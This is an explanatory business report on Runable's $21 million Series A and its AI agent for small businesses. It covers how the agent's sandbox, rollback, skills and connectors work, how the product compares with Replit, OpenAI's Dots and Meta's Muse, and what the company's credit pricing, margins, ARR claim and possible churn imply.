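# Runable's $21 million Series A and its AI agent for small businesses

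## The funding round and the company behind it

Runable is a software company in Bengaluru, India, that sells an AI agent to very small businesses. Umesh Kumar and Saksham Sarda founded it in 2025. On 26 August 2026 the company announced a $21 million Series A, which is usually a company's first large sale of shares to venture investors after seed funding. Susquehanna Venture Capital and Nexus Venture Partners co-led the round, and Together Fund and Array VC invested again, according to Business Standard's *Runable raises $21 million to help small businesses grow with AI agents* (2026).

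An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions and see the results as well as answer. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and model providers bill by the token. A chatbot can write an advertisement, but an agent with the right tools can also place it, look up how many people clicked on it, and rewrite it.

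Each of those steps requires inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, and somebody pays for the computing each time. The cost can grow faster than the number of steps because the model usually rereads the record of its earlier steps before taking the next one. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, then over ten steps the model reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000 tokens from a 10,000-token record. Providers often discount text the model has already read, but that text still costs something. With ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet program, one more user costs the company almost nothing once the program is written.

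Runable's agent builds websites, apps and pitch decks, then looks for customers through advertisements, social media posts, emails and phone calls. The company's plans for the money favor the search for customers. It intends to add marketing channels (places to reach people, such as Google or TikTok), measure campaigns in more depth, and have the agent start fixing campaigns on its own, according to Rediff's *Runable Raises $21 Million To Expand AI Agent Platform Capabilities* (2026), a version of a report by the Indian news agency PTI. It will also expand Runable Academy, a free course for business owners, and hire in engineering, machine learning, product, growth and support.

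Kumar, the chief executive, had already started and sold one company, SkoolStream. By Kumar's own account, it began in a dormitory room at IIT Roorkee, an Indian engineering institute, and Bodhi AI bought it before Kumar had finished the degree. Kumar then worked at Salesforce, a business software company, and came to dislike how slowly large companies move. Sarda began coding at 12 and was working on decentralized payment protocols from 18, according to Pulse 2.0's *Runable Raises $21 Million Series A*. The two now run a team of 15. The company's daily work is in India, but the software review site Findstack lists its legal entity as Runable, LLC, registered in Dover, Delaware.

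Those 15 people serve 1.5 million users, by the company's count. SiliconANGLE's *Runable raises $21M to realize small businesses’ growth vision using AI agents* (2026) reported that most users own businesses of about two people, and that the company named the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil among its markets. Pulse 2.0 lists agencies, consulting firms and cleaning companies as typical trades.

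Nearly all of this comes from Runable. PTI quoted a company statement, and Business Standard, SiliconANGLE and Pulse 2.0 printed identical remarks by Kumar. *Runable Raises $21M Series A* (2026), from the trade site ATDb, opens by calling Together Fund and Array VC "our first believers", which is plainly the company's own wording. These articles therefore amount to one source. *AI agent platform Runable raises $21-M*, from the deal-data firm Venture Intelligence, is more careful than most and says the company "claims" its 1.5 million users. The same caution applies to the size of the team, the make-up of the user base, and Runable's claim that it reached $2 million in annual recurring revenue within three weeks of a launch.

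### How the product changed

Runable began as a tool for automating office chores with little or no programming, not as a marketing company. *Building Iconic Al,Together*, Together Fund's list of its investments, records a seed investment in Runable in 2025 and describes the company as a "No-code/Low-code AI-led Workflow Automation platform". Together's initial cheque is usually between $1 million and $10 million, but that is the fund's general range, not a figure for Runable.

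According to Runable's undated documentation for that earlier product, a user asked for a chore, answered the agent's questions, saved the chat as a workflow, and told the agent in plain English when to repeat it. The documentation's modest example is a workflow that checks every day at 10 a.m. that the Gmail connector appears on Runable's own website and posts the result to a Slack channel. The software directory SourceForge describes a library of ready-made "runbooks" for similar jobs, such as researching the companies on a user's calendar before a meeting.

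The pitch had changed by March 2026, when the company launched Runable 2.0 as a general agent for making things on Product Hunt, a site where developers present new software. According to Product Hunt's *Runable* page, people had to learn PowerPoint for slides, Figma for design and Final Cut for video, and AI had merely produced a new set of separate tools. Kumar had watched people pay for six AI subscriptions to do what a single agent should handle. With Runable 2.0, they would describe a website, a deck or a video, and the agent would produce it. Hazra summarized the procedure in *How to use Runable 2.0 Agent*, a guide on the company's site, as "describe, answer, review, iterate".

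Five months later Kumar was arguing that making things is no longer the hard part. The meaning of "outcome" in the company's marketing had changed too. In March, the outcome a user was to describe was a website, a video, a deck or a report. By August, such things counted only as output. Jishnu Bhattacharjee, a partner at Nexus, complained that month that most AI tools "stop at output" when businesses need outcomes, by which Bhattacharjee meant customers, revenue and cash in the bank.

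Runable's change of direction affects how much its user figures can prove. When it launched version 2.0, the company said it had grown to 500,000 users in three months, and a line at the foot of Hazra's undated guide to that version puts the number of "customers" at more than 750,000. If those counts are comparable with the 1.5 million of August, a third of Runable's users, and perhaps half, arrived while it was presenting itself as a maker of websites, slides and videos. In its March launch post, Runable counted a student with semester-long projects among its successes. These figures are decent evidence that people will try a cheap way to make a website, but weak evidence that the agent can find customers for a business.

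Runable also used the 1.5 million figure for users in its announcement and for customers on its home page, as Findstack recorded it in August. Runable has a free plan, so a user may not have paid anything.

### What a Series A shows

In a Series A, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. Suppose investors value a hypothetical company at $80 million before investing $20 million in it. The company now has everything it had before plus $20 million in cash, so by the same valuation it is worth $100 million, and the new investors own 20% of it. The founders and earlier backers, who previously owned the whole company, now own 80%. They receive none of the cash, which goes to the company to spend. In general, an investment of *I* in a company previously valued at *V* buys a share of *I* / (*V* + *I*).

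The price deserves some weight as a judgement of the company, because venture investors usually examine accounts and usage data that outsiders do not see, and they lose their own funds' money if they are wrong. But it does not show that they expect the company to succeed. Suppose the investors in the invented company believe that it has a 10% chance of becoming worth $1.5 billion and a 90% chance of becoming worth nothing. Their 20% stake, for which they paid $20 million, would be worth $300 million in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of $30 million. Leaving aside the years of waiting and the later share sales that would shrink the stake, this is a good investment even though they expect the company to fail.

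The valuation can also mislead because venture investors commonly buy preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the invented company later sold for $30 million, a 20% share would bring the investors $6 million, but a standard preference would bring them $20 million and leave $10 million for everyone else. An investor with that protection can agree to a $100 million valuation even while doubting that the company is worth that much.

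Nexus Venture Partners and Together Fund have also backed other AI companies, so neither fund needs Runable in particular to succeed. Nexus lists among its deals Gumloop, another AI agent platform, which raised $50 million to automate workplace workflows. Together Fund's portfolio includes two companies whose products overlap with Runable's agent, which makes slide decks and builds software. Presentations AI turns an idea into a slide deck, and Emergent builds software with agents.

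Together Fund's second investment may count for a little more than a newcomer's first, since Together has had about a year to watch the company closely. Shubham Gupta, a general partner at the fund, said it backed the founders at the idea stage and "doubled down within 12 months". But a fund that already owns part of a company gains when the next round goes well, so it has good reason to praise the company in public. Yet Gupta claimed only "thousands of users who run their business on Runable". Even ten thousand such users would be less than 1% of the 1.5 million.

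The round is evidence that four funds with better information than the public thought the shares worth buying at the price they paid. It does not show that the agent brings in customers, much less that Runable makes a profit, since young companies sell shares largely because they expect to spend more than they earn for some time.

### The argument in four premises

Kumar's case for the company is short. "Building software stopped being the hard part," Kumar said. Owners want customers and revenue; AI has automated the creation of software and has left the work that comes afterwards to the owner; Runable exists to do that work. For this to be a reason to invest as well as a reason to build the product, it needs one more step, about money. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

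1. Making software is now cheap.
2. Finding customers is the harder part of running a small business.
3. An AI agent can do that part well.
4. Small firms will pay more for the agent than it costs to serve them.

Sai Araveti, an investment adviser to Susquehanna, said that AI had "made starting a business nearly free". If that is true, it is also true for Runable's competitors. The same models that let a cleaning company make a website in an afternoon also let a rival team build another website maker, which makes it harder for Runable to charge for its own. The company therefore has a good commercial reason to want to be known for something other than its website maker.

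The case for the second premise is weaker than it looks. Kumar said that nobody starts a business because they want a landing page, but this describes what owners want, not what they find hard. Gupta said that 95% of running a business revolves around customers, revenues and operations. Since "operations" can include bookkeeping, deliveries and almost anything else an owner does in a day, the figure does not show that finding customers in particular is the obstacle.

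Kumar also described small firms as "outgunned by companies with bigger teams and bigger budgets" and called this a tooling problem. That is only half true, because an agent might do some of the work of a bigger team but cannot supply a bigger budget. An owner with $300 a month for advertising still has the same amount after signing up, less whatever the agent costs.

To find customers well, an agent has to competently write the advertisement, choose who sees it and keep to what Araveti called "a budget the owner sets". It also has to bring in customers who would not have come anyway. An agent could do all the tasks flawlessly and still fail to bring in those customers, and the owner might not be able to tell. Runable plans to spend part of its new money on deeper measurement and on repairs that the agent starts by itself, which suggests that the company does not regard this work as finished.

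The fourth premise received the least attention in August. Kumar and the investors talked about the revenue of Runable's customers, while this premise is about Runable's own. The price of inference matters here because an agent that checks a campaign every morning costs Runable money each time, whether or not the campaign has brought in a sale. The premise could fail even if the other three were true, because an agent might be very good at finding customers and still use more computing than a two-person firm will pay for. It could also hold if the third were false. Owners might keep paying for websites and slide decks but never let the agent handle their advertising. Runable would then still have a business, though not the one it described when it announced the round.

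## How the agent works and how it differs from rival products

Runable describes its agent in some detail on undated pages that it revises as the product changes. Archived copies from March to June 2026 show the agent shortly before the funding round. They cover building websites and slide decks thoroughly but contain almost nothing about finding customers.

### Building a booking site for a fitness studio

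An agent works in a loop run by an ordinary program. The model can only produce text, so to act, it writes a request in a fixed format, for example to save a file or run a command. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record of the job, and calls the model again. In the loop that OpenAI's *Running agents* describes for software developers, the program repeats these steps until the model returns an answer with no further requests. The program can also pause until a person approves a step.

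Runable's guide to the agent, in a copy from 19 June 2026, shows the same loop from the customer's side, using the example of a booking site for a fitness studio. The owner types a request for the site in plain English. Software creates a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent writes files and runs code, and adds the owner's stored profile to the request. The model reads the request and profile and works out what is missing.

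The agent then displays questions about whether the memberships need a checkout through the payments company Stripe, whether the class schedule should come from a database, and whether the page should show a map, and it waits for answers. The schedule question matters more than an owner might guess, because a site with a database can count the places left in a class. If the timetable is only fixed text, nothing stops an eleventh person from turning up to a class with ten places.

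Runable added these questions after watching people use the first version of the agent. In the post *Introducing Runable 2.0* (copy from 22 May 2026), Hazra wrote that the agent's biggest problem had been starting work before it understood the request. In its guide, Runable now promises a result that matches what the owner meant "on the first try". That promise is too strong, since the company's own example includes a revision.

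Once the owner has answered, the model writes the code, and the loop may repeat many times. The sandbox saves each file the model writes, and downloads and installs any package the model requests. A package is ready-made code for a common job, such as displaying a calendar. If a command fails, the model reads the error message and writes a correction.

Software in the sandbox then serves the unfinished site to a panel beside the chat, where the owner can click through it. This live preview runs without a model. In the example, the owner asks in the chat for the pricing cards to be side by side instead of stacked. The model finds and rewrites the code that controls the layout, and the preview changes.

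Once live, the site has its own web address and database. When a visitor books a class, the site runs ordinary code without using an AI model. Hazra describes one exception, a voice agent that owners can add to a site for visitors to talk to. Each of those conversations needs a model, as does each check on an advertising campaign.

### What happens inside the sandbox

The sandbox comes with Python 3 and two programs that run JavaScript, Node.js and Bun. According to a 19 June copy of Runable's page on the sandbox, it also includes Chrome for reading websites and taking screenshots, FFmpeg for processing audio and video, and Git for tracking versions of code. The agent can install other languages and packages as needed. Owners who know how to program can open the files in a code editor, and anyone can download the whole project.

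Runable sends the conversation to outside companies that run language models, sends requests for images and videos to other AI companies, and saves the results in the sandbox. Its own part of the system consists of the sandbox, the owner's stored information, and the program around the models.

The agent keeps working in the background if the owner's internet connection drops during a job, but its sandbox pauses after 45 minutes without activity and resumes when the owner sends another message. This works well for building websites but less well for advertising, because the agent cannot check whether a campaign is spending money on the wrong people while the sandbox is paused. Another program has to restart it. Runable has built a similar way to start work automatically before, since its earlier product could repeat a saved workflow on a schedule.

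After every reply from the agent, Runable saves a snapshot of the sandbox, including its files, installed packages, running processes, and the state of any database inside it. Rollback restores one of these snapshots. For example, if the agent changes pricing cards from vertical to horizontal and the owner dislikes the result, one click brings back the vertical cards and removes the later messages from the chat.

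The owner cannot undo a rollback, however. To keep both versions, the owner has to create a branch instead, which copies the conversation and the sandbox into a separate chat and leaves the original unchanged. Runable's *Branching and rollback*, in a copy from 19 June, recommends branching before any large change. The owner cannot merge the branches later, so they would have to combine a headline from one with a layout from the other by hand.

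### Memory, skills and connectors

Each new chat starts in a new sandbox, but the agent can still use information saved in its memory, which it checks at the start of each task. Runable's *What is memory* (copy from 19 June) suggests storing details such as brand colors, tone of voice, a logo, and a description of the user's customers. A text entry can hold up to 5,000 characters. The software also adds a profile to every session. Under the limits in Runable's *Custom instructions and profile* (copy from 24 May), the profile's fields can hold a total of 5,300 characters, or fewer than 1,000 words.

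The software stores the text and supplies it to the model again, and the model reads it like anything else the owner typed. This does not train the model, so memory saves the owner from repeating details, such as the studio's green color, but does not make the agent better at marketing.

The agent works from skills, which are sets of written instructions with templates and questions it must ask before it starts. If a user requests a website that takes payments, the agent loads both the website skill and the Stripe skill. Runable's *What are skills*, also in a copy from 19 June, gives the number of built-in skills as 12 but lists 13. They cover spreadsheets, slides, video, website payments and search-engine descriptions, among other things. None of the 13 is for buying advertisements, and the email skill handles transactional messages to existing customers, such as booking confirmations.

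According to a 17 March copy of Runable's *Official vs community skills*, users could share skills that nobody at the company had reviewed or tested. By 19 June, Runable's *Official vs custom skills* divided skills into just two groups, official and custom, and official skills could come from "verified contributors" as well as staff. Who wrote a skill matters more once the agent handles advertising, because a careless instruction can then waste a month's budget rather than just produce an ugly slide deck.

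To work outside the sandbox, an agent needs tools that reach other companies' services. One such tool is a connector, a stored permission that lets the agent read from, and often act in, the user's account with another service. Replit, whose agent builds apps, has users sign in once to a service such as Gmail, and the agent can then read and send their email. Runable's earlier workflow product also had connectors, including one for Gmail. By August, according to SiliconANGLE, Runable's agent could also publish social media posts, send cold emails, make voice calls, and run advertisements on ChatGPT, Meta, Google, LinkedIn and TikTok.

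Rollback doesn't reverse any of these outside actions. Suppose the fitness studio's agent emails 200 former members to offer a free month when the owner meant a free class. Restoring the snapshot brings back the draft but doesn't recall the emails. It could even make matters worse if the agent kept its list of people already contacted in the sandbox. The restored list would show that nobody had been contacted, and an agent that carried on from there could email everyone again. Rollback also can't recover advertising money already paid to Google or Meta. The stop button halts the agent at once but doesn't undo what it has already done.

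For these actions, approval has to come first. Runable's Plan Mode partly does this. The agent researches the request, asks questions, and writes a plan that lists what it will build, in what order, with which tools, and how it will check the result. According to a 30 May copy of Runable's description of the modes, the agent cannot install packages or generate media until the owner approves the plan, and the plan is the only file it can edit before then. Changing a sentence in a plan takes much less work than rebuilding a site with logins, payments and a database. But an owner who approves a plan to "email former members" has not seen the email. A marketing agent needs a second approval, for the message or the amount of money, before the action leaves the sandbox.

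Owners also choose how capable a model the agent uses. The Lite tier is for quick edits, Pro is for most tasks, and Max is for long or difficult ones. Higher tiers use more credits, the unit in which Runable charges for AI work. The tiers run on other companies' models. In a 2 May copy of its model list, Runable named 16 models for ordinary chat, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but did not name the model behind each agent tier. Runable can therefore replace the model behind Pro without changing the tier's name.

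### Where rival products overlap with Runable

Besides its agent, Runable has a Chat Mode that can discuss a marketing strategy or analyze a PDF but cannot run code, search the web or build anything. According to a 2 May copy of its FAQ, Runable gave free users limited access to chat and required a paid plan for websites, images and video. If the same rule applied in August, some of the company's 1.5 million users may never have used its agent.

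The app builders Lovable and Replit are closer to Runable. Both turn a description into working software, much as Runable did for the fitness studio, but Runable says its agent keeps working after the software is finished. SiliconANGLE reported that the company positions itself as more than a website or app builder and calls itself "the operating system for small business".

That distinction lasted about two days, until Replit (2026) released Growth Skills on 28 August 2026. Replit's agent uses these skills to find an app's first customers. They automate some of the work that follows software creation, all of which Kumar had said earlier that month was yet to be automated. One skill launches a cold email campaign through Apollo, a company with a large database of business contacts. According to Apollo's instructions, a user can search for people by job and industry, save them as contacts,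 write a series of emails, and check how the series performed, all from inside Replit. Replit had already announced on 24 July that its agent could send Slack messages in the user's name.

Replit's customers are different, though. Apollo suggests searches for marketing executives at software companies and founders of financial technology firms in New York, which are useful to somebody selling an app to businesses. A fitness studio needs people who live within a few miles and want to exercise more, and local advertising is a better way to find them than a database of job titles. The main difference between Runable and an app builder is now which customers the owner is trying to reach.

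Runable is even harder to distinguish from general agents, which take on almost any job a person can do at a computer. Manus and Genspark became known for these in 2025. Runable 2.0 was also a general agent, and the company promoted its results on tests of general ability. Hazra reported a score of 92.1% on GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant can answer only by browsing, reading files and using other tools. A high score is good evidence that the agent can do research, but it doesn't show whether the agent is good at advertising. Much of the score is also due to the underlying models, which rivals can buy too.

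Runable's components do not distinguish it from rival products either. Anthropic offers connectors and skills for its Claude models, and combines them into plugins that people can share through a directory. Anyone who knows small-business marketing could package that knowledge as a plugin, connect it to an advertising account, and have something very like Runable's product inside a general agent. Runable's advantage is convenience, because it has already done the packaging. A cleaning company with two employees may well pay to avoid choosing connectors itself, but other companies can offer the same convenience.

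### Dots and Muse

Large technology companies have also moved into this work, with personal assistants. OpenAI introduced its version, called Dots, at the end of September 2026. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) explains that a Dot, unlike a normal chat, has its own computer in the cloud, uses apps that the user connects, and keeps working between conversations. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a Dot to watch an internet bill and look for a better deal if the price rises.

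Dots do business tasks as well as household chores like dealing with an internet bill, so the boundary between them and Runable's agent is unclear. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's 2 December announcement, gives the example of someone with a side business. The Dot helps build a website, creates a launch video, and then keeps looking for leads (possible customers) as the business grows. These are almost the same tasks that Runable pitched in August, though they take up one line of a list that also includes apartment hunting.

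OpenAI's example ends with leads and does not mention paid advertising, but a Dot has several of the abilities that advertising requires. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites with saved passwords and that users in the United States can approve purchases inside ChatGPT. An agent that can sign in to websites may be able to reach an advertising account without a special connector, although it would probably be slower and make more mistakes than an agent with one.

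Meta went further on 29 September, when it released a version of its Muse agent for small businesses. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that works in the background toward the business's goals. Bell (2026), in *Meta now has a version of Muse just for small businesses*, reported that it connects to advertising accounts and to audience figures for Instagram and Facebook. Revell (2026), in *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses*, reported that it can draft advertising campaigns and manage the creation of social media content. Holloway (2026), in *Meta Expands Muse AI Agent to Target Small Businesses*, added that it links to the online-shop service Shopify, Slack and Stripe, and that Meta had put safeguards on the agent's spending.

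Of these products, Muse for Small Business is the closest to what Runable announced in August. It serves the same customers and does much of the same work, and its maker, Meta, owns two of the places where a small firm is most likely to advertise. The main difference is that Meta earns money when an owner advertises on Instagram, so it has little reason to recommend moving half the budget to Google. Runable works across five advertising platforms and could recommend that move. How good its agent's advice is on splitting the budget depends on how well it measures the results.

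### Will the model suppliers take the market?

One argument against Runable's long-term prospects is that it rents its models from companies that can sell agents themselves. Suppose the computing needed to serve one business owner for a month costs a supplier $6, and the supplier charges Runable $10 for it. Runable must then charge its customer more than $10 to cover that fee and its own salaries, while the supplier could sell the same service directly for $9 and keep $3.

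On those invented figures, the supplier makes $4 by selling to Runable and only $3 by selling directly to the customer, so it does better not to compete. But if Runable switches to another supplier, the first one makes nothing unless it sells directly, which gives it good reason to undercut Runable. Runable's freedom to change suppliers is normally a strength, but it makes this kind of competition more likely.

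Runable's suppliers also have far more customers than it does. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, 800 times the total number of users Runable reported. Some of OpenAI's users must run small businesses, and OpenAI can offer them an agent inside a product they already use every week, whereas Runable first has to persuade them to try something new.

OpenAI has begun to use its price advantage. When it introduced Dots, chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz that Dots needed so much computing that OpenAI was limiting them to its more expensive plans. About two months later, OpenAI added them to ChatGPT Plus at no extra charge, crediting efficiency improvements. Plus costs $20 a month, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Runable's paid plans started at $25 in May. The two subscriptions do not buy the same amount of work,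 so the $5 gap matters less than how quickly OpenAI made the change. A supplier that makes its models cheaper to run can pass the saving on through its own agent immediately, while Runable has to wait until the supplier lowers the price it charges other companies.

OpenAI has an unusually strong position because it supplies some of Runable's models, sells the ChatGPT advertising space where Runable runs campaigns, and offers Dots. Google also supplies models and sells advertising. Runable needs Meta to advertise a fitness studio on Instagram, though Meta is not on its list of model suppliers.

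One of Runable's possible replies is that it can choose the best or cheapest model for each job, while a Dot presumably has to use OpenAI's. The company's documentation names four suppliers, which is good evidence that it has this choice. Its tiers let it change models without disturbing customers, which protects it if a supplier raises prices or retires a model and helps it keep up with new releases. The newest OpenAI model on Runable's list in May was GPT-5.2, and by the end of September OpenAI was promoting GPT-6 Astra.

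Being able to choose among models does not help Runable against every rival, because any independent company can build a feature that does the same. Replit's 28 August release included one that picks a model for each part of a job by weighing quality against cost. Even the cheapest supplier's price includes a profit, so choosing well reduces Runable's cost disadvantage but does not remove it.

Runable stores information about the owner's business and, according to SiliconANGLE, shares it across tasks, so an owner who has already explained the business has some reason to stay. That reason is weak if the information is only brand colors and a few paragraphs about customers, which the owner could paste into another agent in a few minutes. Rival agents also have memory. Replit's *Memories, custom instructions, and skills* describes an agent that saves useful context from earlier work, and OpenAI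 says that Dots learn what matters to the user. Much of the business information an agent most needs, such as sales and correspondence, is already in Stripe or Gmail, where any agent with the right connector can read it.

A longer record of a customer's advertising would make Runable harder to leave. After a year, Runable might know that the studio's winter offers work on Instagram and fail on Google, and that studios in similar towns have had the same experience. OpenAI could not learn about the other studios from one owner's account. This is the most promising form of the reply, but it depends on a record that Runable does not appear to have built. The memory described in the June documentation holds preferences, notes and images, with no sign of campaign results for one customer or for many combined.

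Runable can also argue that it does more work specific to small firms than a general company is willing to do. The August product partly supports this claim. It combines paid advertising on five platforms with social media, cold email and phone calls, and owners do not need their own advertising account. A large company may be reluctant to let its agent phone strangers on behalf of a two-person cleaning firm, because complaints would be directed at a much better-known brand.

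This reply has been weaker since 29 September. Meta now has an agent for the same owners, and MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026) describes small and medium-sized businesses as a new source of revenue for the company's AI work, so Meta is unlikely to neglect them. Runable can still point to its range of platforms and its independence from any one of them, but neither is worth much to an owner who advertises only on Instagram. If an owner divides $300 a month between Instagram and Google, an agent that divides it better could be worth paying for, but Runable would have to show that its customers get more sales for the same money. Neither SiliconANGLE's report of the round nor Runable's documentation contains such figures.

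## What customers pay and what the revenue figure means

Runable has not published its accounts, but both it and Anthropic, one of its model suppliers, publish their prices. Comparing those prices gives a rough idea of how much Runable keeps when a small business uses its agent.

### Plans and credits

In spring 2026, Runable sold three plans. Starter cost $25 a month for 25,000 credits, Pro started at $50 for 50,000, and Unlimited cost $200 and was capped at 200,000. A credit cost a tenth of a cent on all three, so bigger plans offered no discount. Paying for a year in advance took 28% off Starter and 30% off the other two.

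Chat messages, images, audio and video all use credits, and a video uses more if it is longer, sharper or has sound. Unused credits expire at the end of the month. The plans page said customers could add credits to any plan, but a June copy of Runable's *contact support* page said they could not buy credits separately.

The plans also came with daily credits, 500 on Starter and 1,000 on the others. The company described these as a limit, but they were probably extra credits, as they were by August. A cap of 1,000 credits a day would have let an Unlimited customer use only 30,000 of the plan's 200,000 credits in a 30-day month. If the daily credits were extra, a Starter customer who used everything in a 30-day month got 40,000 credits for $25, or about $0.0006 each.

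Runable changes its prices often. In February, its *pricing and credits* listed plans from $24 to $149 a month and extra credits, which never expired, at $10 for 7,500. By late August the company had cut its paid plans to two, according to Findstack's *Runable Reviews*. Pro cost $20 a month for 25,000 credits, and Max cost $100 a month for 150,000. All users, including those on the free plan, also got 1,500 credits a day. Findstack's *Runable Pricing* lists annual prices of $180 for Pro and $840 for Max, or $15 and $70 a month.

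The August free plan's daily credits added up to 45,000 in a 30-day month, while a Pro customer could use 70,000. As Findstack pointed out, free users could therefore do almost two-thirds as much as people paying $20, if they spread their work evenly over the month.

### What Runable earns from one question

Runable lets owners add AI features to their websites, such as a chatbot that answers visitors' questions about class times. Owners pay for each answer in credits. In an example from Runable, a visitor's question contains 500 tokens and the answer, from Anthropic's Claude Haiku model, contains 1,000. This costs 5.5 credits, which Runable rounds up to 6.

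The example does not give the version of Haiku, but the only one on Runable's model list in May was Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* lists its price as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those prices, the question costs $0.0005 and the answer $0.005, for a total of $0.0055.

On a monthly plan from the spring, 5.5 credits were also worth $0.0055. Runable therefore appears to set the number of credits from Anthropic's list price with no markup, gaining only by rounding up. Six credits bring in $0.006, which leaves $0.0005, a gross margin of about 8%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which here includes inference. That 8% also has to cover servers and card fees.

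A customer on the annual Starter plan paid the equivalent of $18 a month, so the same six credits brought in about $0.0043, and Runable lost $0.0012 on the question. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 questions, which would cost Runable $5.50 at Anthropic's list price. The calculation includes only the monthly credits and assumes that a question still used six credits in August.

| Plan | Price per month | Monthly credits | Revenue from 1,000 questions | Left after paying for the model |
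|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter, spring | $25 | 25,000 | $6.00 | $0.50 |
| Starter, spring, paid annually | $18 | 25,000 | $4.32 | −$1.18 |
| Pro, August | $20 | 25,000 | $4.80 | −$0.70 |
| Pro, August, paid annually | $15 | 25,000 | $3.60 | −$1.90 |
| Max, August | $100 | 150,000 | $4.00 | −$1.50 |
| Max, August, paid annually | $70 | 150,000 | $2.80 | −$2.70 |

These margins are inferred from published prices, not taken from the company's accounts, and they cover only one kind of work. Runable has not published how many credits its agent uses per token, and it may earn much more on images or video than on chatbot answers.

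Rounding up would add little to the number of credits the agent's work uses. It matters most for very short requests, since a question that comes to 0.6 of a credit still uses a whole one. A step in building a website might involve 20,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output, which would use exactly 40 credits under the same formula.

### What could raise or lower the margin

The calculation so far assumes that customers use all their credits, and many surely do not. If each credit used costs Runable $0.001 in inference, a Starter customer who paid $25 and used half of the 25,000 monthly credits would cost the company $12.50, for a gross margin of 50%. Customers on the annual plan would be profitable until they used 72% of their monthly credits. On the August Pro plan, Runable would break even at 20,000 credits, only 29% of the 70,000 available.

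Runable therefore earns the most from customers who pay but rarely use the product, but they are also the most likely to cancel. Its move into marketing makes it harder to earn money from these customers, because daily campaign checks use credits even when the owner does nothing. At 500 credits per check, that would be 15,000 credits a month.

Runable may also pay less than the list price. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, large customers may be able to get volume discounts. A 20% discount would raise the margin on the chatbot question from 8% to 27% on a monthly Starter plan, but the margin on the August Pro plan would still be only about 8%.

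A second possible saving is caching, where the supplier stores text the model has already read and charges less to reread it. On most of its models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price to reread it. For the ten-step job described earlier, in which the agent reads 55,000 tokens in total, Runable would pay the storage price for 10,000 tokens and the reduced price for the other 45,000. The total would equal the cost of 17,000 tokens at the normal price, a saving of 69%.

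Caching suits a burst of work such as building a website, but it does little for a daily campaign check because the previous day's record has already expired. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage at twice the normal input price, but that too expires before the next day's check. Runable may not keep the savings from caching, since it presents caching to owners as a way to reduce their own costs.

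Anthropic also halves the price of work that can wait. Runable could use this discount to draft 200 separate emails overnight. It is less useful for an agent's loop, where each step needs the result of the one before.

Free users reduce the margin because they cost money and bring in none. At $0.001 per credit, a free user who used the full August allowance would cost Runable $45 a month. About 3,700 such users, or one in 400 of its 1.5 million, would cost enough to offset $2 million in annual recurring revenue. Most free users surely use far less, and Runable can give them cheaper models, but a small number of heavy users could still be expensive.

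### The $2 million revenue claim

Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is current subscription revenue scaled up to a year, so a company can reach $2 million in ARR without having collected anything near that amount. Runable says it reached that figure within three weeks of a launch, which would mean its subscriptions were then bringing in about $167,000 a month.

If every customer was on the $25 Starter plan, the revenue figure would correspond to about 6,700 subscribers. That would be about 0.4% of the 1.5 million users the company reported in August, or 1.3% of the 500,000 it reported in March. The August percentage is not the share of users who pay, because the revenue and user figures have different dates. There would be fewer subscribers if some had chosen more expensive plans, and 833 on Unlimited would produce the same revenue.

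Several thousand subscribers is believable for a product with hundreds of thousands of users. But the claim covers only three weeks, so even customers who took out a monthly plan at launch had not yet reached a second payment. The figure therefore shows how many people were willing to try the product, but not how many stayed.

Introductory offers can make the difference very large. Runable AI's *Pricing, Plans, and Credits*, an anonymous guide unconnected with the company, recorded on 20 April 2026 that the first month of Starter cost $1. This is a weak source, and the offer may not have applied at the launch behind the revenue claim. If it did, 6,700 new subscribers would have paid $6,700 in their first month. Runable could still have reported $2 million in ARR by counting each subscriber at the full $25 a month, although some would have left before paying that price.

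Annual plans can also lead to an overstated ARR. A customer who buys a year of Starter at 28% off pays $216 at once, so about 770 such customers would bring in $167,000 in a single month. Multiplying that month by 12 gives $2 million, but their true ARR is $167,000, because none of them will pay again for a year. There is no evidence that Runable made this mistake. The investors could have checked by looking at the subscriptions, and if the launch was the March release of Runable 2.0, they could also have seen several months of renewals before they invested.

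### How many subscribers remain after a year

Churn is the share of paying customers who leave in a given period. If the same share *c* leaves every month, the share remaining after a year is (1 − *c*)¹². Neither SiliconANGLE's report of the round nor Runable's documentation gives a churn rate, so the two rates below are assumptions.

If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, 54% of the original 6,700, or about 3,600, are still paying after a year, and $2 million in ARR falls to $1.08 million unless new customers replace those who left. If 20% cancel each month, only 7% remain, or about 460 subscribers and $137,000 in ARR. To stay at 6,700 subscribers, Runable would have to find about 335 new ones every month at 5% churn and 1,340 at 20%.

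Churn also limits what Runable can spend on its own advertising. The average subscriber stays for 1/*c* months, which is 20 months at 5% monthly churn and 5 months at 20%. On a $25 monthly plan, that subscriber brings in $500 at the lower rate and $125 at the higher one. If half of that revenue is gross profit, Runable can spend up to $250 to attract each subscriber at 5% churn without losing money, but only $62.50 at 20%. Churn is rarely this steady, because people who dislike a product tend to leave early, but the gap between the two cases would remain.

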